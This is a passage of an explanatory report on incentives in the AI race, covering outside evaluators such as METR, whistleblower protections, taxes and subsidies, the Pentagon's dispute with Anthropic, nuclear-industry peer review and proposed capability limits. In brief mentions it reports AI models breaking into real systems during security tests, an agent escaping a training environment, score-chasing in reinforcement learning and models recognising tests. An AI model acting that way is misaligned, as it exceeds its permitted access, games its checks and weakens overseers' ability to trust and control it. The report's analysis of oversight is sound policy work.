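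Preparing material for outside evaluators can reveal problems before the evaluators read it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which led it to the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

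#### Independence and pay

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic but was given free use of the company's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. In August, METR's *Updates* announced funding commitments of about $71 million over six months.

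Karpf doubts that evaluators can stay independent when developers pay so much more. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects poorly paid evaluators to eventually apply for them. METR's $71 million would cover that salary for 100 people for less than two years, before any other costs.

Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to accountants' independence rules. METR's openness about these ties counts in its favour, but it admitted after the Hugging Face incident that it also worries about putting companies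 off.

#### What happens if evaluators object

METR can publish its objections, but it can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, since no law requires it and the White House Accord isn't binding.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, work inside the largest national banks. They can demand records, and the agency can fine a bank, remove its managers or order it to stop a practice. Fees from the banks fund the agency, so a supervisor can take the industry's money and still have power over it. METR lacks this kind of government backing, which Karpf thinks any outside monitor needs.

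METR has one advantage over bank examiners, who must usually keep their findings secret. Legal powers also don't help if supervisors are slow to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Evaluators who could both publish their findings and call on a regulator to act would be stronger than either METR or a bank examiner.

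OpenAI has moved more cautiously than Anthropic. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for what it called a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

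METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning before getting employee-like access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the claim, partly because of its own tests, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

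The October review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the risk that misaligned models would do catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. This reassurance will weaken as the models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal risk report. The review was done under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but Anthropic made no redactions.

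#### The November assessment

In its November work, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models.

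Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

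Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was not false, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to 2.

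In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. The review may have prompted this, though the reasons Anthropic gave were its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

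The public can check very little of METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

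A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be legitimate, because publishing ways to do faster research could speed up the race. But the redactions also protect the company's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a rival. A second evaluator, or a government body with access to the same evidence, could check METR's conclusions without making the details public.

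### Whistleblowers

Employees can notice things that a company doesn't show its evaluators. In the worked game, if a regulator imposes a penalty of 5 on 30% of hasty developers, the expected penalty is 1.5 and both developers stay hasty. If employees' reports raise that share to 65%, the expected penalty rises to 3.25 and both become careful.

Employees can lose a great deal by speaking up. Reports in May 2024 revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements.

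SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

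The European Union's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would ban retaliation nationwide and stop employers from using contracts to waive that protection.

#### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

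The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can have good reason to protect secrets even from an evaluator it has invited. But if the researchers' colleagues can't tell who is right either, they may say less to evaluators, whatever the company intended.

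The case also exposes a gap in SB 53, which does not include outside evaluators among the people to whom employees can safely report. A California researcher who reports a serious danger to the attorney general therefore has clearer protection than one who reports it to METR. A developer could close this gap by putting in writing what its staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish them for it.

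### When warnings fail

Even a genuine warning may not slow a race. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. In the model, labs are so afraid of losing their position in the race that they set the level of risk at which they will act too high, so even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together.

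The worked game can produce a similar trap. Suppose both developers learn that a hasty model might fail, and that its maker would lose 10 if it did. At a 25% risk the expected loss is 2.5, so each developer does what it expects its rival to do. If both are already racing, neither will slow down until the risk passes 30%, though they would have stayed careful at any risk above 20% if they had both started out careful and trusted each other.

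The second result is that rivals may stop believing the evidence labs share if labs disclose it selectively to make a warning seem more severe. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and that a developer warns of real dangers 90% of the time. If the developer also warns in 10% of cases where there is no danger, a warning raises the rival's estimate to 69%. If the rival suspects that the developer does so in 50% of those cases, a warning raises its estimate only to 31%.

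The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself. If the rival in the example could recognise nine in ten false warnings, a warning that passed its checks would raise its estimate to 82%. A developer far ahead of the others may therefore have the most trouble getting rivals to believe its warnings, even though those warnings may be the most important. A trusted evaluator could help by checking the evidence for the rivals.

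Even a warning that rivals believe can backfire, because it may show them how far the sender has got. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can warn defenders about a dangerous capability after finding verifiable evidence of it. For example, a warning that a model can break into banks helps banks prepare, but also shows rivals that such a model is possible. Rivals may respond by making their next research investment sooner. Advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often.

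In Ding's model, paying labs to report produces more warnings, but rivals speed up after a larger share of them. Adding a confidential channel for some warnings can greatly reduce that share.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming much fuller disclosure. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, and all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's illustrative calculation, three racing labs get through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, whereas a common limit on research would stretch it to 69. Gan's labs have no lead to give away, whereas a lab in Ding's model gives away its own progress when it discloses. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that information about rivals' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous.

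Real developers are far from Gan's ideal because they keep their best models and methods to themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows why hidden progress makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep. The longer a company can conceal what its internal models can do, the larger the lead it can build before its rivals respond.

Suppose the payoffs in the worked game are monthly, there is no penalty, and two developers have agreed to be careful for six months. If both keep their word, each earns 36. A developer that secretly cuts its safety work at the start earns 8 a month until its rival finds out and does the same, and 4 a month after that. If the rival takes one month to respond, the cheater earns 28 in total, less than it would have earned by keeping its word. If the rival takes four months, the cheater earns 40. Evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting when a new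 model goes into internal use, without publishing how the company built it. Anthropic gave METR such dates for its autumn assessment, including for models it never released.

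## Taxes, subsidies and government purchasing

Governments can also make rushing less profitable, or caution more profitable, without banning anything. The textbook tool is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to other people (named after the economist Arthur Pigou). If a tonne of a pollutant does $500 of damage to a factory's neighbours, a tax of $500 a tonne gives the factory a reason to cut its emissions wherever cutting a tonne costs less than that.

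Officials can set a tax on emissions because they can count the tonnes emitted and estimate the damage from experience. Nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. Weil's punitive damages range from $10 million to $1 billion depending on which estimate of that likelihood is used, and a tax on AI risk would vary just as widely.

A tax meant only to stop the race is easier to set than one that must match the harm to everyone else, because it only has to exceed what a developer gains from haste. In the worked game, any charge above 3 on hasty developers is enough. Finding something to tax is harder, because a tax office can see a company's profits and electricity bills but not whether it is rushing.

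Taxing profits doesn't remove the incentive to be hasty in the worked game. If the government takes half, a hasty developer keeps 4 against a careful rival, while a careful developer would keep 3. Against a hasty rival, the amounts are 2 and 0.5. Taxing high profits more steeply doesn't remove the incentive either, because a developer that earns 8 before tax still keeps more than one that earns 6 unless the top rate reaches 100%.

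Suppose the government instead puts a levy of 2.5 on the head start a hasty developer gets over a careful rival. This cuts the hasty developer's payoff from 8 to 5.5, so caution is now the better choice against a careful rival. But if both developers are hasty, neither has a head start to tax, so haste still earns 4 against a hasty rival, while caution earns 1. The levy therefore creates a coordination game, in which caution is the better choice only if a developer is more than 86% sure that its rival will be careful. Even if the levy took the whole 8, each developer would need to be more than 33% sure.

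The result changes if the money goes to the careful developer that fell behind. A transfer of 3.5 leaves both developers with 4.5, so caution is better whatever the rival does. Tan's proposal that the winner share its prize works in a similar way. But someone would have to establish which developer had been careful, and that takes the same evidence as granting a licence.

### Charges on computing power

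Computing power is much easier to measure than how careful a developer is. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that utilities already record how much electricity and water data centres use, and that companies already know how to file and pay taxes. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax bills with a simple majority, which often isn't enough for other AI laws. Revenue from an AI tax could pay for the inspectors and testing that other rules need.

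Some charges of this kind exist, but not for safety reasons. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects residents from paying for unused power lines, but it also means a developer saves little on electricity if it pauses training.

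The federal measures that Faivre and Cen list are still proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to pay a one-time tax in shares to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Neither payment would depend mainly on how careful a company is.

A simple tax on computing power could even discourage caution, because safety work such as OpenAI's monitoring also uses computing power. If a hasty developer uses 10 units and a careful one uses 12 for the same work, a tax of 0.1 per unit costs the hasty developer 1 and the careful one 1.2, which makes haste slightly more attractive. The government could exempt safety work, but then developers would have a reason to label other work as safety. Faivre and Cen note that it is hard even to separate electricity used for AI from other electricity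 use. Companies might also move their computing to wherever the tax is lowest.

#### Does expensive computing make AI safer?

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how developers respond to the price of computing power. Each developer decides how much to buy and how to divide it between performance, which improves its chance of winning a fixed prize, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. More capable systems can be harder to make safe, which the model represents with a number, θ. If performance doubles and safety spending stays the same, the odds of avoiding a disaster are divided by 2^θ.

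Suppose a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, or 80%. Computing power then becomes cheaper, and the developer buys four times as much for performance and four times as much for safety. In one of the paper's examples, the extra computing power for safety doubles the odds, but the extra for performance doubles performance, which divides the odds by 2^θ. The odds therefore improve to 5.7 to 1, or 85%, if θ is 0.5, and worsen to 2.8 to 1, or 74%, if θ is 1.5.

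In general, with identical developers, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing power. In the example, α/β is 1. Nobody knows the real values for frontier AI, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how computing power improves safety than on how it improves performance. So a government can't use their model to decide whether to tax or subsidise computing power. The answer in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is also conditional, because it depends on how crowded the race is.

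### Subsidies

A government or a cloud company could also offer cheap computing power to just one developer. In the model, a large enough discount makes a disaster as unlikely as the provider wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can win safely. A small discount can do harm, because the race continues and the developer may spend more of the benefit on performance than on safety.

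Jensen and colleagues found that if only a modest discount is possible, giving it to the more cautious developer is often the wrong choice. It reliably helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but it can backfire if the two developers' views are closer. If the developer is instead cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise its less worried rival. With a comfortable lead, the less worried developer can spend more on safety, and the cautious one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

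These results are patterns found by solving the model numerically for many sets of assumptions, not proofs. The developers in the model can't leave the race, and they care about performance only because it helps them win. A developer that wanted powerful AI as soon as possible might not use a large discount to be safer.

These discounts are unconditional. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts for developers that commit to a level of safety. In the worked game, a subsidy of 3.5 for careful developers would raise their payoffs from 6 and 1 to 9.5 and 4.5, so both would be careful. This would cost the government 7 each time the game is played, whereas a penalty large enough to deter haste costs little beyond enforcement. Jensen and colleagues also summarise a 2021 study by Han and colleagues that gives an argument for subsidies. According to that study, both taxes and subsidies can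 reduce risk, but only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation.

Governments have subsidised safety research, which is different from paying developers to be careful. In 2025, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. If the results are public, such grants can make it cheaper for every developer to be careful. They do less good if developers respond by cutting their own safety budgets.

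### The Windfall Clause

Under a Windfall Clause, AI developers promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. In 2021, Bova, Müller and Harack asked in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* whether it would also slow an AI race.

"Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" adds a windfall clause to the AI race model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner has to donate much of the prize, and its rivals value the donations, losing is less bad for them, so they have less reason to take risks.

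Suppose everyone knows that the leading company has a lead of 0.2, and that enmity is 0.5, so each company values a rival's success at half of its own. The leader sets its safety level at 0.2/0.5, or 40%, and can expect a payoff of 0.4. Now suppose that every company values a donated prize at 0.7, and all of them pledge to donate 68% of what they win. Bova and colleagues' equations then give the leader a safety level of 100% and an expected payoff of 0.8. The leader's payoff doubles despite the donation because it no longer faces a 60% chance of disaster.

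Companies have more to gain from the clause when the race is more dangerous. In the earlier table, the chance of disaster was 67% with two companies, enmity of 1 and μ = 1. In that case, before they know who is ahead, both companies would gain by pledging the entire prize if they valued donating it more than a sixth as much as keeping it. But a company so far ahead that it can already be completely safe has nothing to gain from the clause and might refuse to sign.

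A refusal matters because, in this model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. The model also assumes that the winner keeps its promise. Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause during the race, once they learned who was ahead. After the race, however, the danger has passed and the winner would gain by keeping the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

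No group of frontier developers is known to have adopted such a clause. The closest example was the cap OpenAI placed on investors' returns in 2019. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything more would go to its non-profit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before any investor was likely to reach it. The cap also bound only OpenAI, so it did not make losing to a rival less painful.

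### Government purchasing

A government can use its own contracts to reward caution without passing a new law. In the worked game, both developers are careful if the government buys only from careful developers and its business is worth more than 3 to each.

The US government already requires some kinds of safety from its AI suppliers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a top-secret clearance for its facilities. Its Claude models also needed federal cloud-security approvals, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operational use. These checks reward security and reliability in the government's own systems, but they might not reveal that a developer was careless with models it was training or testing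 internally.

Government contracts may also be too small to change how a frontier developer behaves. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. But losing government business can cost a developer far more than the contract itself if other customers leave too.

#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude without any restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

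After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Its officials said that Anthropic had wanted them to call for permission whenever they needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. They also worried that Anthropic could alter a model in advance to reflect its own moral views. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the military faces real uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control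 over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also showed the court that it couldn't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

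Two courts have reached different results because the Pentagon relied on two separate laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The court held that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but could not impose such broad punishments. The judge noted that the Pentagon had praised Claude and given Anthropic high security clearances while the same restrictions were in force. A day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

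In September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The ruling concerns the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

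Whoever is legally right, a company that limits how customers use its models now has to consider what refusing the government might cost it. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. In the worked game, if a cautious developer loses contracts worth 1.5, the penalty needed to make caution its better choice, whatever its rival does, rises from 3 to 4.5. The comparison is loose because the dispute was about how the military may use a finished model, not how carefully Anthropic built it. A developer could accept "any lawful use" and still test its models thoroughly.

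Competition also weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. But the government was still interested in Anthropic's technology. In April the two sides discussed working together on the company's new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. A developer with a less capable model would probably have found it harder to refuse.

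## Shared safety commitments between competitors, and antitrust law

Developers can change each other's incentives without waiting for a government to act. In a shared safety commitment, each developer promises the others to be careful as long as they are careful too and can show it. If one developer breaks its promise, the others can stop being careful in return, so nobody outside the group has to punish it.

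### How a promise between rivals can hold

Suppose the two developers in the worked game play it every month, with no end date and no outside penalty. Each promises to be careful for as long as the other is, and to be hasty forever after a breach. A developer that breaks the promise gains 2 that month, because it earns 8 instead of 6. After that both are hasty, so it loses 2 every month, earning 4 instead of 6.

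Let d be the value a developer puts on next month's earnings relative to this month's, so that 10 next month is worth 10d today. Keeping the promise forever is worth 6/(1 − d), and breaking it is worth 8 + 4d/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good if d is 0.5 or more, so two selfish companies can hold each other to the promise if each values next month's earnings at least half as much as this month's.

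The calculation assumes that the rival notices a breach within the month. If the rival takes two months to notice, the cheater earns 8 twice before the rival responds, and the condition becomes d² ≥ 0.5. Longer delays raise the minimum d further.

| Months the cheater earns 8 | Lowest d at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Penalties too small to stop a race can still help developers keep a promise. With a penalty of 1 for haste, both developers would be hasty if they played only once. If they play every month and notice breaches at once, the same penalty lowers the required d from 0.5 to 0.25, because cheating then gains only 1 in the first month.

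A rule of ending cooperation forever is fragile, though. If there is a 5% chance each month that one developer wrongly concludes that the other has cheated, cooperation will last only 20 months on average. Under a milder rule, both developers are hasty for two months after a breach and then resume cooperating. This deters cheating if d is at least 0.62, and a false alarm interrupts cooperation for only two months.

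### Why a final winner undermines the promise

Impatience for money poses little threat to such a promise. A company that values money 20% less for each year it has to wait has a monthly discount factor, d, of about 0.98, and it would keep its promise even if it could hide a breach for three years.

But d also has to include the chance that the race continues into the next month. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody wins and the race ends. The same company's d then falls to 0.88, and it will cheat if it can hide a breach for six months. If both developers know exactly which month will be the last, neither will keep the promise at all. Neither has a reason to be careful in the last month, so neither can lose anything by cheating in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

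Cheating may also decide who wins. Suppose secretly rushing for one month gives a developer a 25% chance of a lead so large that it earns 8 a month from then on, whatever its rival does. The required d rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If the chance is 50% or more, the promise can't hold however much the developers care about the future, because the threat of retaliation no longer deters a developer with such a good chance of escaping it.

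AI that speeds up AI research makes a decisive lead more plausible. A promise is therefore easiest to keep while the developers are close together and none of them expects such a lead soon, which is an argument for making one early. It also means that a promise that has held for years could collapse quite suddenly.

### How American nuclear operators check one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body that King and Lenox pointed to, is probably the best precedent for rivals keeping each other careful. American nuclear operators founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it.

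Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including staff from other operators who know what a well-run control room looks like. The team grades the plant from 1 to 5, and the institute keeps the grades from the public. The institute also accredits training programmes and circulates reports of mishaps so that other plants can avoid repeating them. Joseph Rees (1994) describes in *Hostages of Each Other* how chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, which embarrasses those with low grades.

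Insurance, regulation and a shared reputation reinforce the effect of embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the industry, requires the operators it covers to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. Operators also share a reputation, as Rees's title suggests, because another meltdown anywhere in the country might turn the public against every reactor.

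INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote the owner's board a scathing letter about the company's management, and its two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the shutdown was costing the owner money.

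American reactors became more reliable. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't be credited with all of this improvement, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and there were no similar plants outside INPO to compare with. Still, this is a better record than that of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, whose members did no better on pollution than non-members.

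AI developers share a reputation to some extent, as nuclear operators did. In his September essay, Amodei asks every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. But nuclear operators had little competition, whereas a frontier developer can win customers from a rival that pauses to fix a problem. Developers also have no insurer that bases premiums on safety grades.

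The nearest thing AI has to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which organises information-sharing between its members. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. SpaceXAI, one of the four biggest developers, is not a member, and neither is any start-up, so a promise between the members would not cover them.

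### Amodei's proposals for pacing

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei says he came to support it only in 2026 because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents, and slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those behind the Hugging Face break-in might be able to take over the whole internet.

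His plan has three steps. The first is embedded evaluators. In the second, frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. Anthropic has committed only to the first step, because the second needs its rivals to take part and the third needs governments to.

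In November Amodei proposed making part of this law. Two of his five principles for legislation are pacing the frontier in general and a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls the speed limit the most novel idea in the essay and notes that a 14-day version is already running inside Anthropic. With a law, developers would no longer need to trust each other to sign up, which was the weakest part of the September plan. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

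### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal, that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer could pass each threshold only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people themselves became more capable. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

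Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious developers will be left behind. They say OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". Their account partly matches the outcome in the worked game where one developer is careful alone and gets a payoff of 1. However, as Constantin notes, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

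| Proposal | What it would do | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first step | Let outsiders verify promises | Anthropic now, and others that follow or that governments compel |
| Amodei's second step | Set common standards and limit the rate of progress | Frontier companies in democracies, if they agree |
| Amodei's third step | Extend coordination to authoritarian states | Governments that sign |
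| Amodei's speed limit | Limit how fast AI can improve AI | Developers covered by the law |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Cap capability until safeguards are adequate | Developers that agree |

A speed limit and a capability limit affect the leading company differently. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If both halve their speed, the leader keeps the same lead in capability, but its rival now needs a year to cover the distance. If both must stop at the same capability level, the leader waits there while its rival catches up. So the leader should prefer a speed limit and its rival a capability limit. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race. If he is right, each company has proposed the kind of limit that suits it better, though both may also believe in their proposals on the merits.

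### Perplexity as a yardstick

Developers can't keep to a limit on capability unless they agree on how to measure it. OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki proposed in an essay on 22 November. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

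OpenAI measures this on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data, after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is normal, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

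The loss is attractive because it is a single number that a developer gets early and that has fallen fairly predictably as models have improved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a good candidate for one such measure. He also thanks OpenAI for publishing its figures, a small act of cooperation that helps its competitors.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and explaining why the two companies' scores can't be compared. Each company tests on its own code, and some code is easier to predict, so two equally good models could get quite different scores. A developer could also lower its score by testing on more repetitive files.

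His second, more serious objection is that perplexity measures what a model learned in pretraining but not what it learns later from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If developers capped only the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. It can encourage the sort of score-chasing seen in the Hugging Face incident.

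An outside evaluator could address the first objection by testing every developer's model on the same secret text, but this wouldn't address the second. A workable limit would probably have to combine perplexity with tests of finished models, though these are harder to compare over time and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's index isn't a ready-made replacement either, because it is internal and outsiders can't easily check it.

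Pachocki doesn't seem to think developers should wait for a perfect measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist. A company can slow down on its own, but it may break antitrust law if it agrees with its competitors to do so.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

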